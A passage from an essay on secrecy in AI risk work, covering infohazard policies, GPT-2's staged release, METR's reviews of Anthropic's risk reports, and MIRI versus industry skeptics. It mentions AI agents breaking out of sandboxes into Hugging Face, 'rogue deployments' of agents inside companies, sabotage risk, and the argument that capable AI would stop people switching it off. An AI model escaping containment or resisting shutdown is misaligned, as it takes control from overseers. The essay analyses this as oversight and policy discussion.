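Suppose instead that publishing would be beneficial, with a true value of +1, and that the groups have agreed to publish only if all five approve. Each group wrongly objects 16% of the time, so the chance that at least one objects and blocks the release is again 58%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem with the sign changed, and compare it to the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five permanent members can veto a resolution. The curse is as much a reason not to give everyone a veto as it is a reason not to publish.

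A majority vote does much better. If three of the five groups must approve, they release the harmful discovery only about 3% of the time and block the beneficial one equally rarely. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups that can't vote should each be more cautious about acting alone. In one version of their model, each of two groups should act only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54, and with four groups the threshold rises to 1.

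These figures assume that the groups make their errors independently. If they all read the same forum and share the same fears, they will tend to be wrong together. If all five always made the same error, the chance of a mistake would be 16% under every rule, so voting would not help. Groups worried about AI risk have many friends and ideas in common, so a vote among them would correct fewer mistakes than in the model. Adding a few voters from elsewhere would help more than adding another group from the same circle.

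A group also has to know that it is in this situation. If the discovery is secret, the group may not know who else has found the same thing, and asking around could give the discovery away.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their argument. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession as an objection to the whole argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that earlier scholars deferred too much to authority, whereas scientists now win prizes for originality.

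Ellsberg's case also raises the question of who should get a vote on disclosure. The people who could leak the papers were those the government had trusted to keep them secret. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone who would be affected, but don't settle the question. When a decision about AI might endanger everyone, it is hard to see why only the few groups with access should vote. Those groups can't show the secret to everyone, but they could ask a wider set of people what rules to follow.

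People who keep a secret may also have their own reasons to think it important. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to deeper secrets brings status and is many insiders' chief source of power. Bostrom writes that outsiders often have reason to be skeptical when insiders insist on keeping their dealings from scrutiny.

The theoretical case for withholding also comes from a fairly small circle. Bostrom, Shevlane and Dafoe all listed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University as their affiliation. This makes their agreement weaker evidence, though anyone can check their arguments and arithmetic.

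### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture assumes that its alignment research will sometimes reveal how to make AI more capable, so it wrote rules for who may know about each project. It classes projects as secret, private or public. Only people on a written access list may know about a secret project. Staff may share private information with members of particular groups, such as another safety organization, but may not publish it on a forum or in a paper. They may discuss public projects with anyone.

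Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, is its "infohazard coordinator" and has access to everything. Anyone can ask him to make a new project secret, and he has to justify refusing. Anyone on a secret project can propose adding a person to it. If a teammate objects, Leahy decides. He can also veto a person nobody objects to, but should do so only if he knows something the team doesn't. Staff should share secrets by word of mouth where possible. They also sign nondisclosure agreements, and Conjecture says it will dismiss anyone who leaks deliberately, including senior leaders.

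Conjecture's policy makes secrecy much harder to end than to begin. A secret project can become private only if the coordinator and everyone on the project agree. The team can publish something only if everyone on the project agrees and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve. Conjecture was still looking for these outsiders when it released the policy, and named Yudkowsky, Hubinger, Christiano and the alignment researcher John Wentworth as examples.

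To put these steps into the model, suppose that all five members of a private project and three of its four outside advisers must approve publication, and that publishing would be beneficial, with a true value of +1. The chance that everyone on the team approves is 42%, and the chance that enough advisers do is 88%, so the team would publish about 37% of the time. A harmful discovery would almost never be published. Colleagues who talk to one another will agree more often than this, so the real figure is probably higher. But the policy still favors withholding, and Conjecture says openly that its policy leans conservative. That is reasonable if a leak could contribute to a catastrophe and blocking a paper sets research back a few months, but it is a bad choice if, as Bostrom thought, outsiders are especially useful for noticing mistakes about safety.

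#### Who checks the coordinator?

The policy lets Leahy decide alone whether a leak was deliberate, but it requires him to explain himself to everyone who shares the secret and states that his reputation is at stake. If someone accuses Leahy of leaking, the next person in the line of succession judges the case, and Conjecture may bring in outside reviewers.

These safeguards all concern leaks, and the policy offers much less protection if the coordinator keeps too much secret or if a secret project is itself a bad idea. Outsiders have a say when a team wants to publish, but no comparable role when somebody wants to make a project secret. Under the policy, staff should ideally not know how many secret projects exist, so most of them couldn't tell whether the company was pursuing something they would object to. Members of the project can object, but they are the people most committed to it.

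A reader from Lightcone, an organization in the same community, raised a different worry in the comments on Conjecture's post. Only Leahy, the chief executive, would know all the secrets, so he would have nobody to think through the company's whole strategy with. The reader suggested that a second person should know everything too. This would also help with oversight, as long as that person felt free to disagree with Leahy.

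The same reader thought that consulting outsiders could make a decision take months instead of days, and proposed that the outsiders promise to answer within a month. Another reader noted that secrecy becomes harder to relax as more people know the secret, since each of them has to agree. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, and requiring only, say, four-fifths of the members to agree would reduce it.

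#### What the policy achieved

Conjecture published its infohazard policy partly so that others could hold it to account. "Shame on us if we break this principle," it wrote. If outsiders learn of a breach, they can compare the company's conduct with its rules, which they can't do with a group that has never published any. But they can't see whether the company applies the rules sensibly, because the relevant projects are secret. The policy tells staff to say, if asked directly, that they are following an infohazard policy and why. It also advises them that it is usually easier and safer to avoid implying that any infohazards exist. Staff can follow both pieces of advice, but an outsider who doesn't know what to ask will learn very little.

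Conjecture also hoped that other organizations would adopt similar policies so that they could trust one another with secrets. Many people told the company they approved, but it reported that no other organization had publicly committed to such a policy. Anthropic formally reviews difficult cases and otherwise weighs each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI, but it has published less than Conjecture about how its review works. Conjecture's rules have therefore had more influence as an example than as a shared standard.

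### GPT-2

OpenAI withheld a model more openly in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 and released only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the decision, attributes it to fears that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the next version in May and another in August, when it said that it planned to release the largest in a few months unless its research partners found a problem or someone misused the version it had just released. It released the largest in November.

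MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Richard Socher, the chief scientist of Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI on the grounds that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he said they were dangerous and that this was a reason to give researchers access.

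Before OpenAI had released its largest GPT-2 model, two master's students at Brown University made and released their own version of GPT-2. They wanted to show that a malicious person could do the same, and that holding back was therefore futile. The premise that others wouldn't soon find what was withheld was false in this case. But replicating the model took some skill, and OpenAI's delay still kept it from people who lacked that skill.

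In November 2019 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" for GPT-2 and acknowledged that motivated people could build similar models without its help. That finding came from smaller versions, because the largest had only just become public, and OpenAI said that it couldn't be aware of every threat. It also expected misuse to become more likely as these systems became more reliable, which they have. The absence of reported harm in 2019 is good evidence that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, but poor evidence about later models.

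OpenAI also used the delay to study its models and found, among other things, that text from the larger ones is harder to detect.

The GPT-2 episode also left outsiders much better informed than MIRI's or Conjecture's secrecy did. OpenAI publicly explained what it was holding back and why, said what would change its mind, and later reported what had happened. Critics could dispute each step, and the students could test one of its assumptions. One drawback was that the announcement drew attention to what the model could do, but OpenAI could reasonably think that the possibility was already obvious.

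OpenAI still chose which researchers got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make that choice, so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. The board would also help with the question of who should judge, because its members would have no product to sell.

### Two hypothetical cases in cryptography

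Shevlane and Dafoe list cryptography among the fields that are more cautious about publishing than computer security. Publishing and withholding could each make sense there, depending on the case. Suppose a company's AI system finds an attack on a new family of encryption methods that few organizations use yet. The company could publish the attack with a proof that a computer can check, so others could verify the mathematics without trusting the company.

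Outside cryptographers could then judge what the result meant, and designers could repair or drop the weak methods before many people depended on them. If the cryptographers decided the attack didn't threaten anything in wide use, novices who couldn't follow the proof could still learn that qualified people outside the company had read it and weren't alarmed.

Suppose government officials learn of a weakness in a widely used encryption method. They urge everyone to switch to a safer method but keep the weakness secret, so outsiders can't examine the discovery behind the advice.

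Shevlane and Dafoe's framework suggests why the officials might be right to withhold it. A defense already exists, but a great many organizations have to install it, so the problem is more like replacing locks than patching software. Defenders don't need the details to switch, and attackers could use them before the switch was finished. Attackers might learn from the warning that there is something to look for, but without it fewer organizations would hurry.

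Officials who urge organizations to change their encryption quickly, without disclosing why, ask for limited trust. If the warning is mistaken, an organization that hurried loses some money and convenience but still has sound encryption. A group that cites secret findings to argue for halting AI development, or for letting it continue, asks people to risk far more on evidence they can't see.

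## Company risk assessments that the public sees only in part

Anthropic asks for this kind of trust in its risk reports, where it argues that its models are safe enough to keep building and selling. In a risk report, a company lists the ways its AI systems might contribute to a catastrophe, gives evidence about how likely each one is, and arrives at an overall rating such as "very low" or "low". It may then publish a version with some passages redacted and share a fuller one with only its staff and a few outsiders.

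The public version can still be revealing. Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 disclosed that for eleven months the company had run 133 million contractor chats without the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from very low to low. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been skeptical of such documents but changed his mind because Anthropic was volunteering alarming facts it could have kept to itself. He added the condition that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

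Readers of the public version can't test that condition, but METR can partly test it because Anthropic showed it private material for each review in a series that began in October 2025.

### What METR saw behind the earlier reports

Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 dealt with "sabotage", meaning an AI system acting on its own, against its developers' wishes, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not reached one of its danger thresholds. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that it expected the report's argument to depend on. In writing and in interviews, Anthropic's staff answered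 the checklist and further questions, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

METR then assessed how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons fit, whether the company had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether anything removed mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one in place, so readers could see that the rest of the text was intact. The redacted passages covered how the company filters its training data and trains its models, how those models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that rivals could plausibly use these details and thought the public would gain little from them.

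Only one kind of redacted material, Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute," affected METR's assessment. Anthropic had used these estimates to argue that its newer models were not dramatically more capable than older ones. Effective compute is the amount of computing power it would take to match a model's performance using a fixed set of algorithms, so it shows how fast a company's methods are improving. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed that such an estimate existed and that METR had seen it, but kept the number private.

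METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 problems with the company's argument, six of them significant, and the published review listed 12, three of them significant. The number fell partly because Anthropic corrected its report in the meantime. The public got a better report as a result, but never saw the version Anthropic would have published without METR.

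METR handled this differently the following spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared an unredacted version in February 2026 and a revised one in March. METR reviewed both and told readers to rely on its review of the original. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more experiments and worried that Anthropic's tests of the model's behavior were missing things. METR (2026) also drew on outside research and its own measurements, so its verdict did not depend only on what Anthropic chose to share. Its confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which anyone could observe.

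In May METR was much more critical. Anthropic's general Risk Report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of staff who used the models. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that its own earlier research had shown that people are bad at judging such things about themselves. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that readers of a summary had little chance of noticing. The company had considered only the complete automation of research, although AI could speed up research a great deal before that.

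METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. Reviewers in other fields also often judge a paper's evidence separately from whether its conclusion is true. This matters more when a company is assessing its own product, because a company that is right by luck may use the same weak argument for a more dangerous model.

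The February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on private evidence, including the staff survey, internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic summarized this evidence but left out the data, and METR did not review whether that was appropriate. Counting redactions would therefore make the February report look more open than the pilot, although Anthropic had supported the pilot's conclusion much better.

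### Four companies at once

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Each company gave METR access to its best internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its systems were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then one public report. The companies decided which private facts METR could disclose in the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not one that would be hard to shut down.

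METR stated that its report noted every company redaction that was important to its conclusions, but it also acknowledged the limits of the exercise. It mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions, which it called a subjective judgment, and some "interesting pieces of color" were removed without notice. It did not push back against every redaction, because it needed to stay on good terms with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. A commenter on METR's summary wrote that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

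Any company could also leave the exercise silently at any point before approving its disclosures, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. As an invented example, suppose half of all companies had alarming findings, and half of those withdrew, compared with one in ten of the others. Only about 36% of the companies that stayed would then have alarming findings (0.25 / 0.70).

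Still, redactions understandably mattered less here than they did later in the year. METR could test the models itself and publish what it found, and part of the remaining evidence was already public. It had less need to know how fast a company's methods were improving, which was the question in its next assessment. Anthropic had kept that kind of figure private in October 2025.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

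METR published that assessment on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's detailed summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and how much Anthropic used AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for data analysis. Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of its access as unprecedented. That access included measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

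METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with clear answers, at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Its main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the scores from many benchmarks into one number. If a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, it is improving 1.9 times as fast. The estimate varied with the method:

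| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| The index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index, with all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warned that the benchmarks were becoming too easy to measure further progress well, and that it was uncertain how far the scores reflected real-world ability. News coverage left out much of this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems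 around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that this applied only to well-specified tasks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It thought AI could not yet make very important contributions to training without human help, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica.

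Anthropic had the right to redact any private information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of what it had seen but could not describe, which Bot Mutiny lists as key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

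Outsiders can check the overall speed better than any other part of METR's finding. METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 is hardly narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 it published from the index. The missing evidence seems to matter more for judging whether AI is causing the acceleration and whether it will continue, the two questions that determine how worried anyone should be.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

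Anthropic's August report had addressed the same question. Publicly, Anthropic claimed a significant speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2"; privately, it said the figure might be higher. According to Brinsa, the private version also gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, a separate figure from the 1.9 it estimated from the index in November. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

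The public sentence accurately described Anthropic's best guess, and it left out a point in the company's favor, that the guess was probably a little high. But nobody can measure the speed of research finely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. A reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" would have thought Anthropic was below the threshold, while a reader of the private version would have thought it might already have crossed it.

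Fear of helping rivals can't explain this difference. Nobody could train a better model by learning that Anthropic was unsure whether its speedup was just below or just above two. Anthropic evidently agreed by November, since it could have redacted the private wording from METR's review and let METR publish it. Most likely, someone wanted a simple, reassuring sentence, which is a common fault in corporate writing and not proof of intent to deceive. Still, the people who wrote the public version left out an important doubt that they knew about.

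Cotra, who works at METR, judged from the November assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company's filing for its share sale had said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

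### A verdict without its evidence

Readers can learn a good deal from METR's conclusion without seeing the evidence. METR depends on companies for access, so it had reason to go easy on Anthropic, and it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could lead to losing access in future. It criticized them anyway, as it had criticized the February report. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. When evaluators change their minds after seeing private data, outsiders have more reason to think the data are strong than when evaluators find what they expected.

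Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team during talks about a role. The team member declined, METR disclosed the offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. That is good practice, but it shows how few qualified people there are. Brinsa writes that "most" of the METR staff involved reached the main conclusion, so some may not have, and readers don't know why.

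White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the United Kingdom and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious. This agreement adds less than one might expect, because the admission may also have helped Anthropic. The company was about to sell shares, and investors may be glad to hear that it is improving its product twice as fast. The admission would count for more if it could only hurt Anthropic, by alarming people who fear uncontrolled AI.

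The strongest reason for letting more experts read the redacted evidence is that it was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to put it together. If the private figures had clearly supported one answer, another expert would probably have read them as METR did. Since the evidence was unclear, a different specialist might notice something that the researchers with full access missed.

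Cotra's essay shows how far outsiders have to go on assumptions. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, so although she works at METR, she was in much the same position as any other expert reader. She wanted to know how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers if overall progress had doubled. In her model, progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. Since computing power had not grown faster than before, better methods had to supply all of the extra speed. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To get from two units to four, with computing power still contributing one, methods would have to contribute three:

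2 × (1 + 1) = 3 + 1

So methods would have to improve three times as fast, though Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for other assumptions. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. She calculated that in a simple model where researchers' labor and experiments matter equally, labor would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She raised this to perhaps ten times because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated twelve.

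Cotra called her estimate very uncertain, and its agreement with the staff's estimate is weak support, because METR had warned in May about trusting what people report about their own productivity. The withheld material might well show whether her assumptions are right. If experiments matter much more than labor, for example, the true speedup of labor would be well above tenfold. METR saw analyses of bottlenecks and measurements from different stages of training, but the public assessment gives no acceleration figures for the separate stages. Cotra thought that, if the acceleration fed on itself, a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Anyone making or disputing that alarming forecast from the public assessment lacks the most informative figures.

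A reader can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic's models are improving faster on benchmarks than they used to, and somewhat less confident that the speed has doubled. The claims that AI caused most of the acceleration and that nothing obvious will stop it are mainly METR's judgments. They deserve some weight because METR was careful and saw a great deal, but less than a result that several independent groups had checked. The assessment also covers only one company, so it gives limited evidence about how fast others are moving.

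### The reason Anthropic gave

Three weeks before METR published, Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. It then withheld most of the best evidence. White wrote in a letter that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers, which is both a safety reason and a commercial reason for withholding it.

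Commercial and safety reasons apply equally to a redacted training method, so its content can't show which one led the company to withhold it. Redactions to which only one reason applies are more useful evidence. If Anthropic withheld its profit margins, for example, which would help a competitor set prices but not build anything, the reason would be commercial. If it withheld a technique that it no longer used or profited from, but that could still help others build dangerous systems, safety would be the better explanation. An independent reader could sort the redactions this way and publish the number in each group without revealing what was redacted.

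How a company treats its own speed is also evidence of whether safety motivates it. Anyone who thinks rapid progress is dangerous should worry about it everywhere, including at the company setting the pace. In Anthropic's favor, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and has since proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, which would bind Anthropic too. White wrote that Anthropic had begun taking voluntary steps in the same direction, but METR found that it was moving about twice as fast as before. Slowing down, and giving up some money and some of its lead, would be much stronger evidence of a safety motive than supporting a law that may never pass.

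Bostrom argued for secrecy on the grounds that a company with a lead could use it to work on safety, so outsiders would want to know whether Anthropic does. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Anthropic considers information about its computing power commercially sensitive, so it may simply have been protecting a business secret. But this figure is one of the few that could have shown that its secrecy serves its stated purpose.

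Anthropic was willing to show its evidence to METR, which is not a competitor, but has been less willing to show it to legislators. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to the company on 27 November asking for the full assessment. White answered on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that withholding the material made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

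Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted the case for keeping the material from the public, but thought it did not rule out confidential disclosure to members of Parliament, who have to judge the risks to the country. He also thought Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with one another ahead of public safety.

That goes further than the letter supports. Parliamentary committees can leak, and a company that feared helping its rivals would want as few people as possible to read its training data, whatever it thought about public safety. But Anthropic could reduce the risk of leaks, for instance by letting a few members read the document in a locked room, and Byrne's offer of confidentiality removes most of the reason White gave. If Anthropic still refuses, its fear of leaks will remain a reasonable explanation as long as it explains why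 these precautions would not be enough. If it only repeats that the information is sensitive, members of Parliament will have more reason to suspect that it wants to avoid their scrutiny. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December.

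## Proponents' undisclosed research compared with skeptics' proprietary interests

Byrne asked for Anthropic's hidden evidence so that members of Parliament could judge the risk themselves. Someone with less patience might decide that people who hide their work don't deserve belief in the first place. Applied to MIRI, the argument goes like this:

- MIRI has kept most of its research private since 2018.
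- A group that hides its research is less trustworthy than one that publishes it.
- We should have less confidence in what a less trustworthy group tells us.
- So we should have less confidence in MIRI's warning that advanced AI could kill everyone.

But MIRI never hid its reasons for expecting a catastrophe. Yudkowsky published an early version of them in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. *AGI Ruin*, which he posted online in 2022, gave a long list of reasons, and in 2025 he and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

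The proponents' argument begins with the worry behind MIRI's private program, that training can give an AI system goals its developers never intended. Nobody can yet read a system's internal numbers well enough to tell whether its good behavior comes from the right goals or from different goals that happen to produce the same behavior. Whatever its goals, a system more capable than people would have reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off. Developers normally learn from their failures, but they couldn't learn from one that killed everybody. Many people have disputed these steps, and disputing them requires no knowledge of MIRI's private research.

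The claim that secretive groups are less trustworthy is weak when the secrecy comes from a blanket policy, as at MIRI. Trust also matters much more for testimony than for arguments. If an astronomer says a comet will hit the earth but won't share her observations, others have to decide whether to believe her. If she publishes them, her character hardly matters, because other astronomers can observe the same patch of sky.

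Most people can't follow the argument about AI in detail, so they have to trust somebody, but it needn't be MIRI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned about the risks of AI. All three made their names outside MIRI, so MIRI's secrecy gives a novice no reason to side with LeCun over the other two.

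### A failure that outsiders never saw

Secrecy does more damage to the claim that researchers won't learn to align AI in time. Someone could accept the whole argument for the danger and still expect a solution. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that alignment is possible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He is pessimistic because he expects people to find the right ideas too slowly. An obvious way to estimate how fast they will find them is to look at how past attempts went.

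MIRI's leaders lost hope in their private research programme in 2020, and Bourgon treated that experience as evidence in his 2024 strategy update. He wrote that the situation looked dire mainly because people know far too little about aligning smarter-than-human systems, and that there had been little progress, including at MIRI. The institute had come to see more hope in an international agreement, he wrote, because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and because its public communications had been moderately successful. MIRI therefore now campaigns for a worldwide halt partly because of a research failure that outsiders cannot examine.

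How much should that failure count for? Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that alignment is hard, meaning that no small team could solve it in a few years, and that it is manageable. (The numbers here are invented.) If it is hard, MIRI's programme was almost certain to fail, say with probability 0.99. If it is manageable, the programme might well have failed anyway, because most unusual research ideas do. If we put that chance at 0.8, then

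P(hard, given failure) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 55%

The failure has hardly changed anything. But suppose the programme was a very good test, which would have failed only 30% of the time if alignment was manageable:

P(hard, given failure) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 77%

Only people who saw the idea and the work can judge which figure is closer. MIRI's leaders may therefore be right to be much more pessimistic than the public evidence warrants, but they can't expect legislators to fully share their pessimism, since someone who knows only that the programme failed should become only slightly more pessimistic.

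Much of MIRI's remaining pessimism concerns published work, so the researchers it criticizes can respond. Bourgon wrote that most alignment researchers either work on topics that miss the core difficulties or assume those difficulties away. A MIRI staff member added a dissent to the same update, arguing that the institute should keep a substantial focus on research. This person saw a lack of strong technical arguments for the risk, ideally backed by experiments, that would persuade regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. A detailed account of the failed programme might have provided such an argument.

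### Skeptics with a commercial stake

Some of the best-known skeptics work for AI companies or invest in them. They may have private information, and they have a reason to reassure people, so we should ask whether their main claims depend on anything hidden, as we should with proponents.

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs AMI Labs. The company builds "world models" for industry, which are AI systems that learn to predict what will happen around them (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He regards large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, as a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). If investors agree, they have more reason to back him and less to back his rivals. In June, while raising $1 billion for AMI Labs, he warned that AI laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices (Constantin, 2026,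 *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*).

Yann LeCun's reasons for doubting the danger are public, though. In Seoul in October, he said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He said that it mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software, and that developers can adjust language models so they don't give dangerous answers. He added that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and rule over people. These remarks come from a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

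Anyone can weigh these arguments without seeing inside AMI Labs or Meta. The exception for mathematics and software is large, because an AI system would need those skills most to speed up AI research. LeCun's claim that progress is gradual also looks weaker since METR found, the following month, that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, though progress can double in speed and still be gradual. Judging whether it will keep accelerating depends partly on evidence that Anthropic has withheld from the public, which affects LeCun's forecast as much as MIRI's.

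LeCun also told Forlini that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test AI, and called such incidents "totally preventable". To check this, an outsider would need OpenAI's undisclosed instructions to the agents and its records of what they did. Even if LeCun is right, his explanation isn't very reassuring, because a company that can't contain agents that follow instructions would probably do worse with agents that don't. An OpenAI safety researcher also complained that AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity, but gave this as one of the main reasons that AI might cause "great harm to the world".

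Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use, so a slowdown in AI would reduce its sales. He told CBS News that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years were irresponsible and had no basis in science (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). He called such fears a "distraction" (Ruberry, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, 2026). He also put the chance that AI will end the world by 2030 at 0%, and wanted governments to rely on existing laws instead of writing new ones for AI (Revell, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, 2026).

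None of these claims depends on information that only Nvidia has. Taken literally, a probability of 0% would mean that no evidence could ever change Huang's mind, which isn't a scientific attitude either. He may have meant that the chance is too small to matter, but then he should explain how he knows. Hong (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* that Nvidia is stepping in to prevent further break-ins by AI agents, so the company itself doesn't treat them as harmless.

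Huang also said that AI leaders who warn of doomsday "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). LeCun, by contrast, thinks Amodei is "deluded", and that saying AI could kill everyone is the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Huang and LeCun can't both be right about the same person, because a deluded person believes what he says. Forlini also cites a Financial Times report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counseling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress, because they fear their work could cause serious harm. Their distress suggests they are sincere, though it doesn't show that their chief executives are sincere, or that any of them is right.

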